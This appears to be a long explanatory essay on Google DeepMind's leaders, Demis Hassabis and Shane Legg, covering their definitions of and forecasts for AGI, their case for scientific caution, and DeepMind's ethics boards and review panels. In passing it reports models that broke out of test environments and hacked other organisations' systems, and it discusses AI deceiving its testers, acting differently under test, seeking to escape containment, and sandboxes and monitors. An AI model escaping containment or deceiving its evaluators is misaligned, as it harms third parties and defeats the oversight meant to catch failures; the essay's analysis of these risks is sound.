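# Google DeepMind's leaders on scientific caution and public deliberation about AGI

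## Who speaks for Google DeepMind, and what do they mean by AGI?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It develops the Gemini models, which power the Gemini app and parts of Google Search, and scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have spent much of their careers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. Both argue that the people who build such a machine should proceed with scientific care, and that people well beyond the laboratories should take part in discussing what it is for. How much these arguments matter depends on how much influence the two men have over what Google builds and on what they count as AGI.

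### The company and the people

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. By 2026, Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI business, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that the founders' pitch to investors was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By solving intelligence, he explained, they meant building AGI. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $650 million, and Hassabis went on running it from London. Google already had its own AI group, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge,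 according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Nobody now holds the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind, although some newspapers still gave it to Hassabis in October.

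Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its work at the frontier, and that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI. Under the new arrangement, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for the first task and Hassabis for the second. Hassabis advises on models and research, and a Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Hassabis, a Nobel laureate whose advice Pichai listens to, presumably also has more influence than his formal position suggests. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis told staff what, if anything, the chair could block. Hassabis was head of the laboratory when he called for a new body to test AI models in July 2026, but had become an adviser by the time he gave interviews in October.

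Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. In September 2026 he launched the DeepMind Institute, which is meant to broaden public discussion of AGI.

### Two definitions of AGI

Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He had explained what "all" includes at Davos that January, in remarks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. The system would have to come up with conjectures as well as prove them, because people do both. It would have to be capable of creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and it would need that kind of ability in every domain. Hassabis also included physical intelligence, the control that elite athletes have over their bodies.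 He judged the systems of the time to be nowhere near AGI.

To test the inventive part, he has proposed an "Einstein test", which would train a model only on what physicists knew before one of Einstein's breakthroughs and see whether it could make the same breakthrough unaided. Press reports differ on which breakthrough he means. The Free Press Journal (2026) gives a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, as the target. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives a cut-off of 1901 and the discoveries of 1905. Both versions require the model to invent something rather than recall it.

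In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle at least the range of mental tasks a typical person can. He reasons that if the bar were lower, the machine would still fail at things we expect of anyone, and if it were much higher, many people would fail too. Full AGI comes later, when a machine can cover the entire range of what human minds can do, including developing new physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence would go beyond that and be far more capable than any human, but Legg concedes that every definition of it he has come up with had significant problems.

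Before he used people as the yardstick, he tried in his 2008 thesis to define intelligence in purely mathematical terms, by scoring an agent on how well it does across an enormous space of possible environments and giving the simpler ones more weight. This measure is impossible to compute exactly. It also depends on which abstract computer one uses to describe the environments, because that affects how simple each one looks, and no choice of computer is uniquely correct. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that this left a free parameter in the measure. Changing it changes which tasks count for most. Human intelligence in a human sort of environment seemed to him the natural way to fix the choice, since we know that it exists and is powerful.

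Legg has also described a test for AGI. Testers first assemble perhaps thousands of tasks for which they know how well people typically do. A single failure disqualifies the machine. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two, with permission to look inside the system, to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If they find none after a few months, Legg would say that for practical purposes AGI is here. In December 2025 he thought that no system would pass. Models could use some 150 languages, but they were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as a new employee does, and they made mistakes on questions such as how many lines leave a given point in a diagram.

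Suppose a company releases an assistant in 2028 that can learn a job over several weeks, read diagrams, and play a newly invented card game. Testers trying to make it fail spend three months without finding an everyday mental task it can't do. But when given the physics of 1911, it produces only a competent summary. The assistant would be minimal AGI but not full AGI by Legg's definition, and not AGI at all by Hassabis's, even if everyone agreed about what it could do. Legg says people constantly give him dates for AGI that are decades apart. He often finds that they mean different things by the term, and sometimes that he agrees with them about what will happen.

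The confusion matters once a public decision depends on the word. Suppose a parliament has resolved to hold a major debate on AGI, or to require a licence for it, when it arrives. In the story above, the debate is due in 2028 under Legg's definition. Under Hassabis's, it is not yet due and may not be for years, even though the assistant already does much of the country's office work. Most paid mental work doesn't require Einstein's abilities, so questions about jobs and incomes arise at the lower threshold. Questions about machines that surpass human scientists can perhaps wait for the higher one.

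Neither threshold is a good signal for the public to start deliberating, though, because waiting for either would probably mean starting late. Legg's test takes months to run and requires a machine that already exists. Legg also stresses that abilities arrive unevenly, so a system could be superhuman at something dangerous while still failing the diagram question.

Google DeepMind as a company words its definition of AGI much as Hassabis does. CNA, citing a Financial Times report on the launch of Legg's institute, reports that the laboratory defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

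### When they expect it

Legg's forecast has changed little. When Patel interviewed him in the GPT-4 era, he already expected AGI around 2028. In December 2025 he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI within a decade. In September 2026, according to CNA, he was still "comfortable" with the 50% and thought it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

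Then in late November Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised the figure to 65%. The report calls for some caution because it does not quote him, and it refers to AGI "before 2028" where Legg had spoken of minimal AGI by 2028, so the new number may refer to a different event or an earlier deadline. The outlet presented the revision alongside two weeks of scientific results that researchers had obtained with AI, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. If those results did change Legg's estimate, that is a little surprising, because they show what machines can do at their best, whereas minimal AGI depends on the dull tasks at which machines still fail and people do not.

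Hassabis's forecast has moved much further. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's October 2026 magazine profile, reports that he expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces his forecasts back to December 2025, and *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, includes a remark from April. The calendar years in the table are calculated from the date of each statement.

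| When | Where | What Hassabis forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Axios | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Davos | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | interview | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | around Google's I/O conference | about 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier | Tom's Guide |
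| June 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
| July 2026 | his own essay | "only a few short years away" | none given | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal magazine | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

Press accounts of his "previous" forecast disagree mostly because they use different earlier statements as the starting point. The magazine's three to five years matches what he said at Stanford, since 2029 to 2031 is three to five years from the middle of 2026. (澎湃新闻 reports that he said "three to five years" at Stanford, with a further margin of a year, which appears to count the same margin twice.) The Free Press Journal cites longer windows he gave at Davos and at a summit in India in February, and calls the exact trajectory disputed. The middle of his range has moved about one year earlier since Stanford and about four years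 earlier in the nine months since Davos.

Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, took the Stanford remark as a contradiction. He accepts the demanding definition from Davos, thinks the reasons Hassabis gave there for a longer wait still hold, and expects no AGI this decade. Forecasters may change their minds, and Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But according to the same article, Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the matter seriously. That motive is respectable, but it makes his numbers harder to read as plain estimates.

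It is also unclear which kind of AGI Hassabis's date now refers to. When he listed the missing pieces in April 2026, he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, all of which an ordinary office worker has. A machine that acquired them would be well on its way to Legg's minimal AGI but might still be far from being able to devise general relativity. Yet the October profile repeats Hassabis's definition of AGI, which includes the full range of human cognition. If we take that definition at face value, he expects full AGI by the end of 2029, while Legg, in his last directly reported forecast, gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. These forecasts are easy to reconcile only if full AGI follows minimal AGI very quickly. Otherwise, either the two men disagree or Hassabis has come to use a looser definition than the one he states.

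Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then speed up the next round, could shorten the time between minimal and full AGI. CNA notes that researchers report AI agents can already write software and help develop AI, which has raised worries that the technology will outpace the means of controlling it. Hassabis's July essay lists controlling "recursively self-improving systems" among the problems on the horizon. If that happens, a public that had counted on having some years between the two stages to make up its mind might not get them.

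For practical purposes, Hassabis's policy proposal avoids the word AGI. It covers frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and calls their developers frontier labs. A model would qualify by passing thresholds on a set of benchmarks that a standards body would regularly update. The definition would therefore change as the field advances, and testing could begin before people agree on what general intelligence is.

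### Three claims that travel together

Hassabis and Legg's appeals contain at least three claims, though people who quote them tend to treat them as a single position. All three appear in the July essay. The first is that developers should build AGI carefully, testing their systems rigorously and allowing themselves enough time to understand what they have made. The second is that AGI needs international cooperation, because it will affect the whole planet and because competitors who are racing each other will not take that time. The third is that society should decide how to live with AGI, because the people who know how to build it have no special authority on that question.

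None of these implies the others. A laboratory can be very careful without consulting anyone. Governments, or a handful of companies, can agree on tests or even a slowdown that the public learns about only afterward. And a public with real power to decide might choose to go faster, perhaps because it wants the cures for disease that Hassabis has repeatedly promised. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for another. A long list of safety tests, for example, helps show whether Google is careful, but not whether anyone outside Google could tell it to stop.

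In the essay, Hassabis also gives society a smaller role than the phrase "society should decide" suggests. He assigns the technical risks to the best scientific minds, working within a shared international framework. He says technologists alone should not settle the questions that remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges": what economic models will let everyone thrive, what values to live by, and where people will find meaning. He does not list whether to build AGI, or how soon, among these questions.

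## What would it mean to approach AGI scientifically?

Hassabis has argued for careful development in much the same words since before ChatGPT was released. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls interviewing him in November 2022, a few weeks before the release. Hassabis told him "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto, and TIME printed the remark in January 2023. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. According to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023), he again rejected "the typical Silicon Valley thing" of breaking things and fixing them later when he spoke in Toronto in October 2023.

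*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives the fullest account of the approach Hassabis favors. It is a friendly interview conducted by James Manyika, a senior Google executive. For Hassabis, using AI responsibly means testing systems rigorously, claiming no more for them than the tests support, and trying to foresee the side effects of releasing them. He thinks developers should also apply the scientific method to AI itself by studying a system's abilities, limits and risks, building guardrails based on what they find, and checking whether the guardrails work. He contrasts this with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. He thinks that mentality has its place and has produced amazing progress, but that AI is too consequential for it.

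He would apply the same standard to any announcement of AGI. He would want several clear cases of invention, followed by an exhaustive search for holes in the system's abilities.

### The argument

Neither Hassabis nor Legg has set the argument out in steps, but their remarks over fifteen years add up to something like this:

1. AGI could do enormous good or enormous harm.
2. Nobody can measure the risk, and experts disagree about how large it is.
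3. Developers are making systems more powerful faster than they are learning how those systems work.
4. Nobody could undo some of the mistakes that a powerful system might make.
5. Given enough time, testing and research can close the gap in understanding.

Therefore developers should test and understand each step before they take the next.

In a 2011 emailed questionnaire for AI experts, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He was already giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that greater awareness might lead companies and governments to panic secretly and start an arms race.

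Hassabis was no more precise in December 2025, when he said that the risk of a catastrophe was not zero and that nobody could quantify it, according to Infobae's *Demis Hassabis advierte sobre la IA* (2025). In between, he and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) dates the statement to 30 May 2023, and Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists both men as signatories.

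Not knowing how dangerous AGI is does not by itself favour caution, because it also means not knowing whether the danger justifies delaying cures for disease. *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI* (Davies, 2023) reports the answer Hassabis gave at London Tech Week in June 2023. He said the precautionary principle is the only right course when uncertainty is high and the possible impact is huge either way. His answer depends on some mistakes being irreversible, which is the subject the two men say least about. If developers could repair every failure, moving fast and fixing things afterwards would work well, as it has for most software.

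Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for cures. Hassabis gave a good reply to this in spring 2026, in Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have taken the last steps to AGI together in a CERN-like effort, making sure they understood each one, even if that took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, laboratories could have built many specialised systems that each do one job, and people could have used the new medicines, materials and energy sources that came from them. If he is right, most of what patients want from AI doesn't have to wait for AGI. But specialised systems can be dangerous too. TIME mentions researchers who found that their drug-design AI could easily produce deadly new chemicals.

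The claim that research will close the gap is the least supported part of the argument. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, write that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve" the technical and ethical problems, which is a statement of faith. Someone who doesn't share that faith can accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that nobody should build AGI.

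Another question is whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they try to build AGI. In the 2011 questionnaire, Legg called this a chicken and egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One reader objected that understanding a class of designs is different from building one, and that researchers could verify that the class was safe before exploring it. The objection is right in principle, but in 2011 nobody had a class of designs to verify.

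In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, a DeepMind podcast episode from March 2022, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at some point. "Potentially," he said. He suggested that as AGI got closer, the best thing might be to stop trying to improve the systems' performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. He imagined gathering the world's best scientific minds for this and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

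Under this plan, researchers study real systems, which addresses Legg's worry, and they do so before the last step. But someone has to recognise when to pause. Hassabis said he would look for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, or a system that picks its own problem to solve. Those signs are very close to what he now asks of a candidate for AGI itself, so a laboratory that waited for them might pause only after it had taken the last step.

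### What cautious optimism permits

Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that he was a cautious optimist, according to t3n's *Demis Hassabis über AGI*. In a March interview quoted in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he also said that developers must be "bold and responsible". A company could describe almost any conduct in these terms, so it matters what they rule out.

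They permit building AGI and selling AI products along the way. A strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid both until the developer had shown they were safe, and Hassabis has never asked for that. He told Axios that decisions on when and how to release a system should involve understanding it scientifically first, which rules out releasing a system to discover what it does. He is also wary of irreversible steps. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on a later episode, reports that he called the open release of a model a one-way door, because the developer can cut off a bad actor's access to a proprietary model but cannot recall an open one.

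Hassabis doesn't quantify how much understanding is enough. In the Huge Conversations interview, he says a company can't fully understand a system until millions of people have stress-tested it, however good the company's own testing is, which weighs against waiting for full understanding before release.

The arithmetic supports his point. Suppose testers give an assistant 10,000 varied tasks and it does nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% only when *p* is above roughly 3 in 10,000. So the testers can't confidently exclude a failure rate of 0.03%. If people then use the assistant a million times a day, that rate means 300 harmful acts a day, so public use would quickly reveal failures that the tests missed.

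But the public finds these failures by suffering them, and Hassabis complained to TIME that people were the guinea pigs. That may be tolerable when a system invents a citation, but learning from the first case is no use when a system gives out working instructions for a pathogen. Cautious optimism therefore has to mean something like letting developers learn from the public about failures that people can recover from, while requiring them to find the others before release. Hassabis favours a staged release, in which hired attackers try the system first, then a closed group of users, then everyone. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the developer knowing in advance which kind of failure a new system is likely to produce.

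The calculation also assumes that the system will behave the same way in use as it does in tests. In the same podcast, Hassabis named deception as the first dangerous ability he would test for, because testers can't trust any of their other results if the system can deceive them.

### AlphaFold as the model case

Hassabis says he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more things like AlphaFold. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment typically took a doctoral student an entire PhD. Over decades, biologists deposited around 170,000 shapes in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these, and by 2020 it could predict a new protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Hassabis and Manyika, its average error was less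 than the width of an atom.

Experimenters needed that level of accuracy for the predictions to be useful. People outside DeepMind could also check it. A biologist who doubts a prediction can determine the structure in the laboratory and compare the two, which is slow and expensive but doesn't require trusting DeepMind.

Hassabis told Huge Conversations how DeepMind decided what to release. In a 2021 meeting, which a film crew recorded, the team was planning the usual arrangement, a server that would return a structure for each protein sequence scientists submitted. Hassabis calculated on his phone that, at ten seconds a protein, DeepMind could fold all 200 million proteins known to science within a year. That would take about 63 machines and was probably less work than running the server. DeepMind folded them all and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free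 public database. It also published the method in *Nature* in 2021.

The institute is the only outside partner Hassabis mentions in that interview. He gives speed, usefulness and saved effort as reasons for the release, and does not mention misuse or advice from outside experts. An anecdote about one meeting is poor evidence of what else DeepMind did, but it shows that the choice to release everything looked obvious to him as soon as he saw it was possible.

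By his count, more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold. Within about a year of its release, some teams had combined it with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the ring-shaped gateway into the cell's nucleus. The promised medicines are further off because most of the work is still in basic biology. Some drugs have reached clinical trials.

AlphaFold's record is good, and Hassabis understandably wishes the rest of AI had developed the same way, but its problem was unusually well suited to this approach. The question was definite, and other researchers had spent decades working out the 170,000 protein structures that served as known answers. No comparable archive exists for whether a general system is safe to run. AlphaFold also only predicts a structure, whereas an agent goes on to act. An agent may also have reason to behave differently when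 it is being tested, which a protein predictor does not.

### Keeping a system in the laboratory

By October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of the closed environments where their developers were testing them and hacked into other organisations' systems. On 14 October, ten weeks after becoming chair of Google DeepMind, Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that these incidents were "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He said they were minor because the systems weren't yet very powerful, but that such incidents could be major within the next couple of years.

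Hassabis proposed several remedies. NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years* reports that he thought developers should probably test new models first in offline "sandboxes", closed computing environments where an agent can't attack other people's networks. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* adds that he wanted defenders to have new models before general release, so that they could find and repair weak points in software before attackers got the models. He also urged the industry to bring in containment experts from biology and the nuclear sector. In The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026), he asks for certification that is proportionate to the risk and can change quickly as the technology does.

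All of this is sensible, and offline testing seems overdue. But an assistant that books travel and writes software needs the internet, so testers who cut it off will see less of what it does in use. The comparison with biology and nuclear work is also imperfect. An agent that can write code may look for a way out of its containment, which a virus does not do. AI companies also contain a model for only a few months before selling it, while containment laboratories are meant to keep dangerous material in permanently.

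Hassabis has conceded part of this. In the podcast that discussed deception, he said he thought sandboxes and ordinary security would be enough for intermediate systems but would not contain an AGI smarter than its makers. He expected researchers to devise better methods for such an AGI when the time came, perhaps using other AI systems as monitors. In the same month as the Dublin speech, he forecast that AGI was two to three years away. If he is right on both points, offline sandboxes could soon be inadequate, and researchers need to develop the better methods quickly.

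### Legg's proposal: an agent that reasons about ethics

If a very capable system can't be contained, its safety has to come from how it makes decisions. In *System Two Safety*, a short talk named after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought, Legg (2023) proposes a way to achieve this. His modest target is an AGI at least as ethical, and as well aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person. He observes that such a person would not turn the world into paperclips, so reaching even this standard would be progress.

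Legg then said that any such system needs three things. The first is a model of the world at least as good as a person's, including an understanding of people and their values, because a powerful agent that misjudges the consequences of its actions is dangerous. The second is reasoning that is just as robust, and the third is a clear specification of the values its makers want it to follow. He thought future AI models might plausibly supply the understanding and the reasoning within a few years. He also thought the specification was not too hard if the makers wanted fairly normal human values, since the model would already have learned what those are.

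With these in place, the makers would build a loop that has the agent deliberate before it acts. For example, a hospital might ask such an agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent would list its options: open weekend clinics, move patients to other hospitals, or delete names. It would then predict the outcome of each, including that deleting names would shorten the list but leave people ill. After comparing these outcomes with its specified values, it would reject the deletion and recommend the clinics.

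Legg asked his audience to come and tell him why this was a terrible idea. Critics in the AI safety community responded to a similar account he gave Patel by arguing that better understanding and reasoning make an agent more capable but do not give it the right goals. A skilled swindler, for example, understands honesty very well. An agent could reason flawlessly about the ethics of the waiting list because its training rewarded such answers, while something else in the system determined what it did when the stakes were high.

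Legg's defenders reply that his loop not only teaches the agent ethics but also makes the ethical comparison part of how it chooses actions. The usual alternative is a small filter that checks the actions of a much more capable system. They say this is easier to get round, because the system can learn to satisfy the filter without meaning to. If the whole system thinks through the consequences of an action, it can notice that it is about to mislead its operators. It can also check whether the action would break a rule.

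The reply makes the proposal better than a filter, but it doesn't answer the objection. Legg's three requirements cover what the agent knows, how well it reasons and what its makers have told it to value. None guarantees that the agent's deliberation determines what it does. If the agent writes down its reasoning, testers can read it, but they still have to find out by experiment whether that reasoning produced the decision, which is hard if the system can deceive.

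Legg also says in the talk that capability and safety can't be separated, because a safe system has to be very capable. If he is right, this complicates the wider argument. Developers can't simply hold capability still while understanding catches up, since some of the safety they are waiting for would come from the next, more capable model. Any laboratory that wants to go faster can say this about its next model, and sometimes it will be true.

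### What a company can supply

Scientists are not especially cautious people. The method Hassabis admires is a way of finding things out, and scientists have used it to learn how to make weapons. People who trust science mostly trust the arrangements around it: scientists publish their results, others repeat the work, reviewers with no stake in it look for errors, and a researcher who sees something alarming can stop.

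DeepMind published AlphaFold, but whether to publish its Chinchilla research was a harder decision. By early 2022, its researchers had found that the industry was training many of its leading models inefficiently, and that developers could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing this work would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use it to release more powerful systems without firm guardrails. DeepMind published it, partly because "we weren't the only people to know", Hassabis said. He also suggested that the industry might soon have to end its habit of open publication. Companies have a commercial interest in publishing less too, but caution gives reasons both for and against publication, because outsiders can use the same paper to find mistakes or to copy the system.

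Letting others replicate its work is harder for a company. Anyone can compare AlphaFold's predictions with new experiments. With a secret commercial model, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests if the developer gives them access, but they can't repeat the training. Rivals often repeat the training in private, so more companies gain the capability without added scrutiny.

A company can't independently review itself, but it can invite outside reviewers and publish their findings. DeepMind's ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, drew its members from across the company, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim chaired it. When members disagreed, DeepMind's executives decided. Such a committee may be useful, but it lacks the independence of the outside regulators who oversee the nuclear industry. When Hassabis recommended that industry's lessons in Dublin, he spoke of its containment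 systems and experts, which are easier for AI companies to adopt than outside inspection. On the same day, according to NDTV, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies seemed to be putting too little time and money into testing because competition was so intense. The Commission had written to all the major developers to ask what safety measures they had.

That competition also affects how free a company is to pause. Hassabis told the Axios audience in December 2025 that rigour gives DeepMind an edge and that the market will reward the most responsible suppliers. If so, a careful company loses little by pausing. But a few months later he described a ferocious commercial race that everyone was locked into, as well as rivalry between the United States and China. That description is hard to reconcile with a market that rewards patience.

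Alphabet also owns DeepMind, which would have to persuade its parent company to let it abandon a product, whereas a university scientist who abandons an experiment may only lose a grant. TIME asked Ibrahim what would happen if DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's disagreed, or if someone crossed DeepMind's ethical red lines. "We haven't had that issue yet," she said.

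## How did DeepMind try to limit Google's control over AGI?

By the time Ibrahim gave TIME that answer, the founders had spent most of a decade preparing for a serious disagreement with Google. Between 2013 and 2021, they tried several ways to give control of AGI to a body other than Google's management. These attempts are better evidence of what the founders wanted than their speeches are, because the attempts were private and the founders may have given up money for one of them.

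### The terms of the sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. He didn't have to sell DeepMind, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine *1843* that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. The company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. Google offered far more money and computing power, and Hassabis hoped to get both while DeepMind kept running itself as a separate entity.

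Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, first reported on 26 January 2014 that DeepMind had pushed for an ethics board, which was meant to devise rules on how Google could and could not use the technology. Of the founders, Suleyman pressed hardest for it, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis.

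The best evidence of how much DeepMind's founders cared about limiting Google's control comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor. In a 2017 Guardian article that the Oxford Martin School republished, he said that Google's offer, to the best of his knowledge, was not the highest financially. DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee the laboratory's work. Tallinn added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

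They also sought a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, treats this as a condition of the sale. Without seeing the wording, outsiders can't tell whether such a ban would cover only what DeepMind built or also what Google later made from it.

The board's purpose was unclear even in 2014. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether it was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. Hassabis gave a modest explanation, laughing that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, "but we are on the first rungs of the ladder", in a remark reproduced by 9to5Google. The same article describes him as setting up the board inside Google, so it may not have been the neutral body that Tallinn had in mind.

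### A contract about AGI

Hodson reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, according to a person familiar with it. The agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It also put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of a governing panel called the Ethics Board. Hodson's source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another source told him that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all sat on the board.

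DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement. 9to5Google repeated his account without adding evidence, so the story depends on a couple of unnamed people who may have had reason to make DeepMind's position sound strong.

Even if they were right, the board's power depended on details that nobody has made public, such as its voting rules. Suppose it had six members, the three founders and three Google executives, and they split evenly over whether Google could put an AGI into its products. The founders could block the product if Google needed a majority to approve it, but not if the board needed a majority to forbid it.

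Somebody also had to decide when the technology had become AGI. The imaginary assistant from 2028, which can do ordinary office work but can't devise general relativity, would come under the board's control if the contract used Legg's lower threshold. Under Hassabis's definition, Google would keep control of it and could spend years building products and data centres around systems that fell just short of AGI. After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, people could also argue about whether a new system was DeepMind's technology.

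It also matters whether the founders held their seats personally or because of their jobs. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that Suleyman went on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he had led. He then left DeepMind for a policy role at its parent company. If his seat depended on his job, Google had a simple way to change the board's majority.

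Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a meeting of an AI safety council at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, after Google bought DeepMind. Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. If this council was an early form of the promised board, the board included outsiders at first and had become much more internal by the time Hodson's sources described it. There is no public record of either body making a ruling. The Ethics Board that Hodson describes had nothing to control, because DeepMind had not built AGI.

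### Outside panels in practice

DeepMind did create one panel of outsiders that met. In February 2016 it set up a health division under Suleyman to develop Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. Streams needed confidential patient records, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. Its membership was public, it first met in June 2016, and it planned to meet four times a year.

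Mike Bracken, a member of the panel, quit in December 2017. According to several people Hodson spoke to, he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, the outside members of a company's board, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, replied that its governance was more radical than Bracken had expected, because members were not bound to secrecy.

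They were talking about different powers. Members who can go to the press can embarrass a company and sometimes change its decision. But the panel lacked directors' power to vote down a plan.

The difference mattered in November 2018, when Google announced its own health division and, five days later, DeepMind said its health work would move there. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and Hodson thought DeepMind seemed to have broken this promise. DeepMind answered that no contract had moved yet, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the patient data for other products. This was a reasonable answer about the data, but nothing in Hodson's account suggests that the panel had a say in the move. The reported AGI agreement would not have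 applied either, because a hospital alert system is not AGI.

Google also made its own, briefer attempt at outside oversight, announcing an external council on AI in March 2019. Newspapers also called the council Google's ethics board, but it was separate from the board promised in 2014. In a 2023 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that setting up the council had taken two years. Its members had no legal power to block a technology or to investigate anything outside their remit, and they would have known only what Google and DeepMind chose to show them. Suleyman still considered it a significant first step.

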